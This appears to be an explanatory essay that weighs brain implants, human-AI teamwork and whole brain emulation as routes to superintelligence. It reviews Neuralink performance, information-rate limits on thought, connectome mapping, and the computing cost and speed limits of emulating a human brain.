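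Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, makes the best-known brain implant. Fintool, a site for investors, describes an implant with 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, each about 20 times thinner than a human hair. A surgeon removes a piece of skull and a robot inserts the threads into the brain. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and 26 by June, according to Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026).

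### Restoring a function and exceeding it

Engineers measure cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A user who picks the right square out of 1,024 every second transmits 10 bits a second, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^10, or 1,024, squares. Antipov (2026) reports in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* that Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits a second in the autumn of 2026. The company says most people without a disability are slower. Tesla North puts ordinary mouse users at 8 to 10 bits a second.

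The margin is small and depends on the test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people managed only about 5 or 6 bits a second with a mouse, and less than half a bit with Brainfingers, a headband that requires no surgery. Some of Neuralink's progress comes from software. Its engineers trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, which cut some users' calibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. A new mode also makes the cursor jump straight to the target the program predicts the user wants.

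Speech implants are still slower than ordinary speech; a comfortable speed for narration is about 160 words a minute. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, reports that a Neuralink patient with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% of words wrong. Teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had reached 62 and 78 words a minute in 2023. A patient of the University of California, Davis, has the longest record of everyday use, at more than 3,800 hours at home. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he works full time with the implant.

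The clearest case of an implant user outperforming healthy people involves reaction time. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) compared a paralysed man, who clicked through his implant, with 20 people who pressed a button. In a braking test he reacted faster than 18 of them, presumably because his signal didn't have to travel down an arm and move a muscle. In a simpler test he was again faster than the group, but less accurate. Clicking faster would help with tasks like racing games, but not with understanding physics.

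Healthy people have tried interfaces that don't need surgery. In 2025 Meta's Brain2Qwerty decoded what volunteers were typing from the magnetic fields around their heads, but it got about a third of the characters wrong on average. Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words* describes the project's 2026 work as a new path to communication without surgery, though for people who can already type, the system is slower and less accurate than a keyboard.

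An implant that improved memory or reasoning would be more relevant to superintelligence. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. They stimulated it with patterns modelled on each patient's successful recall, and memory scores rose by about a third. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the result may show repair rather than enhancement. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies only for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or vision loss, although Contrary Research reports that the company's long-term aim is to augment human ability.

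### Bostrom's objections to implants

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers implants unlikely to produce a superintelligence, partly because surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study he cites, Parkinson's patients with deep-brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. A paralysed person might accept that risk, but a healthy person would want a large gain in return. Electrodes can also move. According to McGill's *2026 Annual Report*, up to 85% of the threads in Neuralink's early work were displaced, though software changes kept the device usable.

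Better engineering could eventually answer this objection. Neuralink is working on inserting threads without removing the brain's tough outer membrane. In November 2026 it received a patent on an interface made of living neurons, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Technicians would grow the neurons outside the body and lay them on the brain's surface, where they would grow into it. Electrodes or a camera would record the new cells' activity, and light would make them fire. Unlike wires, the neurons would not have to push brain tissue aside.

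Bostrom also objects that people already have excellent interfaces. He estimates that the retina sends nearly 10 million bits a second to a visual cortex specialised for interpreting them. A screen could give a healthy person almost any information an implant could, and more cheaply, and he points out that nobody needs a cable in the brain to use the internet. This argument is persuasive for information entering the brain but weaker for information leaving it, where Musk sees the real problem: "You just can't communicate through your fingers."

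Direct communication between brains faces a different obstacle, which is that each brain develops its own way of representing concepts. Computers can exchange files because they share formats, but one person's pattern for "justice" would be meaningless in another's brain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, extends the point to skills. Years of correcting mistakes have fitted a pianist's brain activity to that pianist's hands and hearing, so copying it into someone with different hands would not make them a pianist. Jiang allows that stimulation might speed up practice.

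A brain might learn a new signal format, as children learn a language. Vinge suggested in 1993 that because people learn flexibly, a slow link might not need to reach precisely chosen neurons. For a fast link, he proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the electrodes. That might work, but it would give up the main advantage of implants, which is that adults could use them.

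Bostrom's most important objection is that the brain itself would still limit how fast people think. Supplying more data would do little unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved, and those parts make up most of the brain. Replacing them all would amount to building a human-level AI, which would not need to be implanted in a person.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister's estimate of how fast people think and act supports this objection. They use the example of a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

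Typing could be slow because fingers are slow, so researchers also look at tasks that separate perception from movement, such as blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record holder memorised an arrangement in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. Other activities give similar rates.

| Activity | Bits per second |
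|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The table covers a tenfold range, so "10 bits" is only a rough average. But the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit more than a billion bits a second, over 100 million times as much. At 10 bits a second, someone who learned without sleeping for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. If the 10-bit estimate is right, an implant that delivered textbooks faster would not help anyone master every field. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict he would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits a second.

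Results so far fit the prediction. Neuralink's cursor record is close to 10 bits a second, and 75 words a minute is about 6 bits a second by the typist's formula. This is weak evidence, though, because today's implants record from so few neurons that the hardware could be the limit.

Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, replied to the estimate in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate even though the plate contains only a few characters. He also argues that experience is much richer than 10 bits a second, so people who have lost their sight want to see again, not to hear a computer describe the room. Both points are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but neither is a reason to expect a healthy person to think faster with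 one.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher information rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Angle calculates that just describing a body's posture ten times a second, with 14 groups of joints that can each be in 10 positions, takes about 465 bits a second. An implant might therefore let someone control a complicated robot body very well, but that is a different ability from reasoning.

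Jiang raises the more serious doubt that the measurements can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain, because they all come from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang still expects diminishing returns. A decoder may detect several words a speaker is considering, but the speaker still has to decide which one to say. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

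Bits per second are also a poor measure of how good a thought is. A chess grandmaster who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 moves produces about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit a second, while a beginner who moves at random produces bits much faster. If an implant improved the thinking before each choice, it could make someone far more intelligent without raising their rate. The 10-bit estimate counts against implants that only widen the connection. The main objection to an implant that improved reasoning is Bostrom's, that engineers who could build the necessary machinery could build an AI instead.

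### People with computers

Vinge's intelligence amplification includes direct links to the brain, but most of his proposals need no surgery and treat a person with a computer as one enhanced mind. He expected amplification to be an easier route than pure AI, and thought every improvement in people's access to information already raised their intelligence in some sense. He proposed decision software that people would guide as much as it guided them, and chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers.

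Chess players have tried teaming up with computers. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, largely because they were good at deciding when to trust which program. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, nearly every game is now a draw.

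*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 SD better than people alone, but 0.23 SD worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, working with it improved their performance by about 0.46 SD, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by about 0.54 SD. The combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something than on those that involved making a decision.

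In two medical experiments, people using a language model did worse than the model did alone. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Bean and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 members of the public to identify possible medical conditions from written scenarios. The language models alone identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them, partly because the users left out important details when describing the problem.

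Workplace studies are more mixed. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) set product-development problems for 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Working with AI improved an individual's performance by 0.37 SD, compared with 0.24 SD for working with a human colleague. But in a trial by the evaluator METR, Becker and colleagues (2025) found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR repeated the work with newer tools, the estimates shifted towards a speed-up, but they were hard to trust because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

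All these experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Better models make a person more productive, but they also leave fewer errors for the person to correct. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and its human partner overrules it in 20. If the AI was wrong in 6 of those and the person corrects all 6, the other 14 changes replace right answers with wrong ones, and the team scores 82. To improve the score, the person must be right in more than half of the disagreements in which one of them is right. If the AI gets 99 cases right, even a perfect partner can raise the score by only one.

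A person can still contribute a great deal by knowing something the AI doesn't, such as how a patient looks or what a client actually wants. In *SRG 4*, one commenter argued that a team of humans and improving AI "has no upper limit to intelligence", because people would make up for the AI's weaknesses. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first conceded this but said the AI's abilities would go unused without human initiative. That could be true of a team in which the person only chooses the goal and approves the result. Such a person may have great power, but their mind is no better than before, and someone of ordinary ability could replace them with little loss.

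An implant that provided a faster link from the brain to an AI agent would save almost none of the total time a task takes, because typing a request takes seconds and the agent may then work on it for hours.

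## Building an emulation of a human brain

An emulation would not be limited by food, nerve fibres or a single lifetime, as a biological brain is. But nobody has built a complete emulation of any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with about 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

### From living tissue to software

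Researchers usually start by recording brain activity while the animal is alive. They can alter its genes so that neurons glow when active, then film the glow through a microscope. This method, calcium imaging, can follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse, but it is too slow to catch every firing. Electrodes are fast enough, but they can record only a few thousand neurons at most.

The next stage destroys the brain. Technicians soak it in chemicals that preserve its structure, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. If each slice is 30 nanometres thick, one cubic millimetre of brain makes about 33,000 slices.

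Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians fill it with a polymer, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, that swells and pulls everything apart evenly. A light microscope blurs details smaller than about 200 nanometres, but after a twentyfold expansion it can show details of 10 nanometres. Dyes can also mark particular proteins, which helps identify types of neuron and synapse that are hard to tell apart under an electron microscope.

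Software then traces each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes, such as splitting one neuron into two or merging two into one. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) reports that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Google's PATHFINDER software, released in 2025, reduces the human work about 80-fold by rejecting tracings that don't look like real neurons. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make tracing easier by giving every neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels.

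The wiring diagram shows where signals can go, but not what each neuron does with them. Modellers therefore give every neuron an equation. A common simple one treats the neuron as a leaky container that fills up as signals arrive:

τ × dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

*V* is the neuron's voltage, which drifts back towards a resting level, *V₀*, at a speed that depends on τ. Each *s* is a signal from another neuron, and each *w* is the strength of that connection, which is negative if the signal makes firing less likely. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *V* resets. More detailed models divide a neuron into compartments and track the flow of charged atoms through its membrane.

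A full emulation also needs update rules, which change the *w* values as the brain learns, and a simulated body to supply sensations and carry out movements. Modellers can then check whether the emulation predicts recordings they did not use to build it, and whether its body behaves like the animal's. They can also switch particular neurons on or off in both the animal and the model and compare the effects. This test is especially valuable because a model can predict ordinary activity well even when its mechanisms differ from the brain's.

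### The scale of a human scan

Tracing the thinnest branches of a neuron requires images with three-dimensional pixels about 10 nanometres across. A cubic millimetre contains 10^15 such pixels, so a human brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres contains 1.2 × 10^21. At one byte per pixel, that is 1.2 zettabytes, or 1.2 trillion gigabytes. The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a report by Zanichelli and colleagues, gives 1 to 1.4 zettabytes. The report itself gives twice as much, which would fit two bytes per pixel. Compression might reduce the total by a factor of up to 128.

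Imaging would also take an enormous amount of microscope time. Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that 20 electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume, so imaging one would take about 270,000 microscope-years, or 27 years with 10,000 microscopes.

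Expansion microscopy is not yet faster. One method, LICONN, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. At that rate, imaging a human brain would take about 900,000 machine-years. Some light microscopes already collect data 56 times faster, but not yet in enough detail. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's resolution, the total would fall to about 16,000 machine-years. The tissue would also need a lot of space. Expanding it twentyfold in every direction increases its volume 8,000 times, so a 1.2-litre brain would swell to nearly 10,000 litres, although laboratories could process it in small blocks.

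Schons estimates that the price of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mouse neurons are bigger and more complicated, and proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. The last two rows of the table show how far the price per neuron would have to fall for a whole-brain map to cost about a billion dollars.

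| Brain | Neurons | Price per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, first map (1986) | 300 | $16,500 | $5 million |
| Fruit fly, recent price | 140,000 | $100 | $14 million |
| Mouse, proofreading only | 70 million | $1,000 | $70 billion |
| Mouse, target price | 70 million | $10 | $700 million |
| Human, target price | 86 billion | $0.01 | $860 million |

The human target is one ten-thousandth of the recent price for small animals. PATHFINDER is a large improvement but would not be enough. People using it can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, so one cubic millimetre would take about 15,000 hours and a human brain about 18 billion hours. Proofreading would have to become almost entirely automatic. If it does, Schons expects the first human map to cost about $100 billion and later ones, which could use the existing microscopes, to cost tens of billions each.

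### Worms, flies and fish

Biologists completed a connectome of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986 after 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, combines the connectome with a physical model of the worm's body to produce a virtual worm that can crawl. But biologists had measured only a few of the channels that carry electrical signals in the worm's neurons, so the modellers estimated many values from other species. The simulated neurons controlled the body but received no sensory signals from it. In BAAIWorm, a model published in 2024, signals run both ways between the neurons and the body, and the virtual worm reproduces the real worm's zigzag movement. Neither model can learn, although real worms learn to associate smells with food.

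Even a complete wiring diagram leaves out some of the communication between neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Researchers activated neurons with light and watched how the others responded. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

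Models built from wiring alone have been more successful for fruit flies. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model of all the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fly's brain. Each simulated neuron followed a simple leaky integrate-and-fire equation. The connectome supplied the connections, and software inferred from images of the brain whether each connection encouraged or discouraged firing. When the researchers activated the sugar-detecting neurons in the model, the signals spread to neurons that control feeding, and the activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also predicted which neurons take part in grooming.

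This is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about behaviour. Sebastian Seung, a leader of the mapping project, said that mind uploading for a fly "is becoming mainstream science", according to The New York Times' *After a decade, scientists unveil fly brain in stunning detail*. But Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test so that it would not interfere. A real fly's brain is always active, and its response to the same taste can vary with hunger.

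In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself, and then ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest achievement. The company connected Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensations to the brain model, reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "turn". The team chose some of these links by hand. A separate model of the visual system also runs, but Eon Systems calls its activity "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. The simulation largely lacks learning and hunger.

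The most damaging criticism, made in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, is that the body came with controllers already trained to move its legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into steps, and Eon didn't simulate them. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced a similar video, so the video can't show whether the connectome was doing anything useful. One test would be to scramble the connections and see whether the simulated fly stopped behaving normally. Carboncopies, an organisation devoted to brain emulation, responded to the dispute by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

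Later maps include the missing nerve cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map published in June 2026 that links the fly's nervous system to the rest of its body. The map suggests that local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour, so replacing the nerve cord with ready-made controllers omits something important. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. It contains about 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

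Within days, programmers had connected the map to the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the code behind several such demonstrations and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. In one, a virtual fly plays a rhythm game, but its creator said the fly had learned only one track and made little use of what it saw.

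Fish may provide a better test. Young zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can film nearly the whole brain and then map the same animal. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva as it responded to moving images and other stimuli, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. Modellers will eventually be able to compare its wiring with its activity. The team expected to finish the connectome in 2026, but in September Live Science described a map of the larval zebrafish brain as a near-term goal. Janelia is moving many of its scientists from flies to *Danionella*, a tiny fish that is transparent even as an adult. NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reports that the number working on it may rise from about 10 to 100 or more.

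### Simulations of mouse and human brains

In November 2025 the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions announced a simulation of a mouse's entire cortex, the brain's outer layer, on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and it models each neuron in far more detail than the fly model does, including the neuron's branches and the electrical changes along them. But the simulated cortex was in a resting state, with no body to control, and its wiring came from databases of mouse cell types and connections. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, and an American project aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

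The largest simulation has as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Schons reports that the model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real speed, which would have taken about ten hours. The researchers extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. MRI shows the main bundles of nerve fibres but cannot show individual neurons, let alone synapses. They also gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number.

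| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (OpenWorm, BAAIWorm) | About 300 | Connectome | Crawled |
| Fruit fly (Shiu's team) | 140,000 | Connectome | Responded to taste and touch |
| Mouse cortex (Fugaku) | Almost 10 million | Databases of cells and connections | Produced resting activity |
| Human (Fudan) | 86 billion | Guesses from an MRI scan | Ran for five minutes of brain time |

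The larger simulations show that computers can handle networks of this size, but they are weak evidence that a human brain can be emulated, because a network with guessed connections can be as large as a brain without reproducing anyone's thoughts.

### Why data is the bottleneck

A computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times as many as a worm has. A lack of computing power therefore can't explain why there is no convincing worm emulation. According to Schons, the main problem is finding the right values for the equations, since even a simple neuron model has between 100 and 10,000 such values.

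Recordings of neural activity help, but they often aren't enough to determine how strongly neurons are connected. Suppose a neuron receives signals from two others that always fire together, and it responds with a strength of 10. The two connections might each have a strength of 5, or one might have 9 and the other 1. No amount of recording would reveal the difference, but activating each input separately would. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want many more experiments in which researchers switch neurons on and off, as well as larger recordings.

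The recordings are also far from complete. The best ones from worms cover about half of the neurons, for only a few minutes at a time. Worms are hard to record despite their small size, because their heads swing quickly and their bodies twist into shapes that tracking software can't follow. In mice, researchers can record a million neurons about 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would give about 17 trillion measurements a second, nearly a million times as many. Optical recording can't reach deep into the brain because light doesn't travel far through the tissue, and enough electrodes to reach every neuron would badly damage the brain.

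Researchers building a human emulation would therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their shape, connections and molecules, which can all be studied after death. They would first have to learn how a neuron's structure relates to its behaviour in animals with brains small enough to record almost completely, then show that the same relationship holds in larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Without it, even a perfect human connectome would leave most of the values in the emulation's equations unknown.

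### Connections that can change

Most existing brain models keep the strength of every connection fixed. An emulation built this way could still retrieve old memories, because they depend on existing connections, and it might hold a telephone number in mind for a few seconds through continuing activity. But once that activity stopped, it would keep no memory of the experience.

Henry Molaison, an American who lost most of both hippocampi in an operation in 1953, is the nearest human comparison to an emulation with fixed connections. He could hold a conversation but soon forgot it. He still improved with practice at tasks such as drawing while looking in a mirror, so some of his connections were still changing. An emulation with fixed connections could form neither lasting memories nor new skills, so it could not become superintelligent by mastering field after field, however fast it ran.

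The simplest update rule strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides are active together:

change in w = η × x × y

Here *x* and *y* are the activity of the two neurons, and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose the connection strength *w* is 1.00 and η is 0.01. If both neurons are fully active (*x* = *y* = 1), *w* rises to 1.01. If either is silent, *w* stays the same. This rule is far too simple for a brain because it can only strengthen connections, so they would keep growing. Real changes also depend on the exact timing of the signals, on chemicals such as dopamine, and on sleep. Some fade within a second, while others last for years and involve growing new synapses or losing old ones.

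Long-lasting changes are the hardest to study. The microscopes that show a whole network's synapses in detail work only on dead tissue, so researchers can't image the same brain before and after it learns something. They can grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them in a known way and then examine them, but each sample gives only one result, and neurons in a dish may not learn as they do in a brain. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need, but if each cost $100, a million would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion.

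It is also unclear how accurate the rules have to be. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one commenter argues that artificial neural networks tolerate a lot of damage and noise, so brains probably do too, and a rough copy might work. Another replies that such errors are mostly independent and tend to cancel out, whereas a tiny dose of LSD changes the whole brain's behaviour because it shifts many synapses in a similar way. The first commenter answers that tests on small groups of neurons would expose that kind of error.

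The reply about LSD applies especially to update rules, because a mistake in a rule affects every connection the rule governs, and the effects accumulate. If a faulty rule weakened each connection by an extra 0.1% a day, an hour-long test on a small group of neurons would almost certainly miss it, but the connections would lose half their strength in about two years. An emulation could pass its early tests and still slowly lose its memories or change its personality.

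Some definitions of emulation would include a model that never learns anything. The minimum standard on the website of Zanichelli and colleagues requires nearly all of the neurons, accurate wiring, several cell types and realistic timing, but not the changing connections a model would need to learn. Schons's list of necessary parts is stricter. It includes changes in wiring due to activity, along with hormones and some brain cells other than neurons. He knows of no existing model that has all of these parts.

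### A generic brain or a particular person

Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. It would work like a typical human brain but would not have any particular person's memories or personality. An upload instead requires a detailed scan of one person's brain, because that person's distinctive memories depend on their own synapses.

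The first worm connectome combined parts of several worms. This worked fairly well because worms have nearly the same neurons in the same places. Human brains differ much more, and people have learned different things. If half of a generic brain's connections came from someone who speaks only French and half from someone who speaks only Japanese, we would have no reason to expect it to speak either language. Modellers might have to start with something more like an infant's brain and let it learn, which would require accurate rules for how the brain changes as it learns and years of simulated experience.

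An upload of an adult would start with that person's knowledge, so it would not have to repeat their childhood. The general equations for each type of neuron, and probably most of the update rules, could come from research on other people's brains, with adjustments for genetic differences. The individual scan would supply the wiring and the strength of each connection. Without good update rules, the upload would remember the person's past but could not form new memories.

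Either kind of emulation could be a starting point for weak superintelligence, since both would share the human brain's design. But anyone who wanted to copy a brilliant physicist, or a person whose values they trusted, would need an upload.

An upload would also be harder to check than a generic model. If researchers building a generic model found that they had missed an important molecule, they could scan another brain, but scanning a person for an upload would already have destroyed the only original. A preserved sample would help only if it still contained the missing information. Researchers could compare the upload with old recordings, or ask friends whether it seemed like the same person, but a convincing imitation might pass those tests too. A better test would be for the person to write down some private memories before the scan, with the written record kept out of the model. An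 upload that could recall those memories would be much harder to explain as an imitation.

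## Running, copying and upgrading an emulation

If researchers solved these problems and ran a faithful upload of a gifted physicist at normal speed, it would be about as good at physics as the original and no better at diplomacy. It would not be a weak superintelligence on either definition, because it would be neither faster than a brain nor better than the best people in practically every field. Whether it could become one depends on how fast computers could run it and what engineers could change in it.

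### What one emulation would cost

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo by a writer using the name djbinder, estimates that running one emulation at human speed would take between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. At $2 per chip per hour, the middle estimate of 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The figures are rough, and djbinder produced the detailed calculations with help from Anthropic's model Claude.

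The starting point is a model by Zanichelli and colleagues that divides each neuron into five compartments. A program recalculates the whole model 10,000 times per second of brain time, or once every 0.1 milliseconds.

| Part | Number | Operations per second for each | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 3.45 million | 3 × 10^17 |
| Synapses | 170 trillion | 80,000 | 1.4 × 10^19 |

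An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations of this kind a second, so the calculation would take about 209,000 chips. The chips would also have to fetch the data for every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second, which raises the number to between 400,000 and a million.

Nearly all of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so at more than 99.9% of updates, no signal has arrived at a given synapse. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, and each update takes about 100 operations. At one signal a second, this cuts the work of updating synapses by a factor of 800. The whole simulation would run only 10 to 50 times faster, because the program still has to recalculate every neuron at every step and pass signals between chips. djbinder also assumes less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed of each chip,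 and adds the update rules for long-term learning, which Zanichelli and colleagues left out.

After these changes, about 5,000 chips could do the calculation but not store the brain. The synapses' state would fill about 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storage alone would take about 44,000 chips. The middle estimate of 20,000 therefore relies on deleting many of the weakest synapses without harming the mind, which nobody has shown to work in a realistic brain model. Without this deletion, the price is about $80,000 an hour.

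Computers of roughly this size already exist. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the American supercomputer El Capitan has more than 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can do 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second, which is in theory enough for one emulation. djbinder uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026. Together they could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 20.

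### The speed limit

To run at human speed, the computer has to finish each 0.1-millisecond step in 0.1 milliseconds, or 100 microseconds. To run *N* times faster, it has only

time per step = 100/N microseconds

The time for each step includes both calculation and communication, because in djbinder's model every chip waits for signals from the others before starting the next step. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons. A neuron takes about 345 operations per step, so a chip has to do about 1.5 billion operations. With less precise arithmetic, it can do 130 trillion operations a second, so the calculation takes about 11 microseconds.

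| Speed-up | Time per step (microseconds) | Time left for communication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 89 |
| 5 | 20 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | None |
| 100 | 1 | None |

djbinder concludes that an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. This limit applies to a fixed number of chips. With ten times as many, the calculation would take only 1.1 microseconds, though the bill would rise to $400,000 an hour. Communication would then be the obstacle, since one round trip across a data centre's network takes about a microsecond, which rules out 100 times human speed however many chips the owner buys. The cheapest emulation would also be the slowest. On 10,000 chips, the calculation alone would take about 23 microseconds, too long for even a fivefold speed-up.

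The true limit could be lower. An emulation at five times human speed would run 600 times faster than the Fudan University simulation, with more complicated neurons and less than 1.5 times as many chips. Nobody has published tests of event-driven programs on close to 20,000 chips. But chips may not need to exchange signals at every step. A signal between distant parts of a real brain can take several milliseconds to arrive, so the chips simulating those parts could communicate less often.

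Five times human speed is well short of the "several orders of magnitude" that Bostrom requires of a speed superintelligence. It would also be expensive. At that speed, an hour of the upload's thought would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for an hour's work by a senior professional.

### Why other estimates differ

Simpler neurons would make an emulation faster but not much cheaper. djbinder estimates that a neuron modelled as a single point needs about a hundredth as much computation as one modelled with several compartments. The calculation for each step would then take about 0.1 microseconds, leaving communication as the main limit on speed. But the chips would still have to store the same synapses. Schons also estimates that a human brain would need about 20,000 processors, using the simplest possible neurons, and expects the processors to spend most of their time moving data.

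Other estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. The table converts some of them into H100s, counting only the chips needed for calculation.

| What the computer has to do | Operations per second | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Perform the brain's tasks by any method | 10^15 | 8 |
| Run djbinder's emulation (middle estimate) | 6 × 10^17 | 5,000 |
| Emulate a network of firing neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 |
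| Emulate neurons' electrical behaviour in detail | 10^22 | 77 million |
| Emulate their metabolism as well | 10^25 | 77 billion |

The last three rows come from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 work, as listed in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. If an emulation needed the detail in either of the last two rows, all the world's AI chips combined could not run it in real time.

The top row is Joe Carlsmith's conclusion from a 2020 investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. That is several hundred times less than djbinder's figure, but djbinder's figure is for an emulation, and a program could match a person's abilities without being one.

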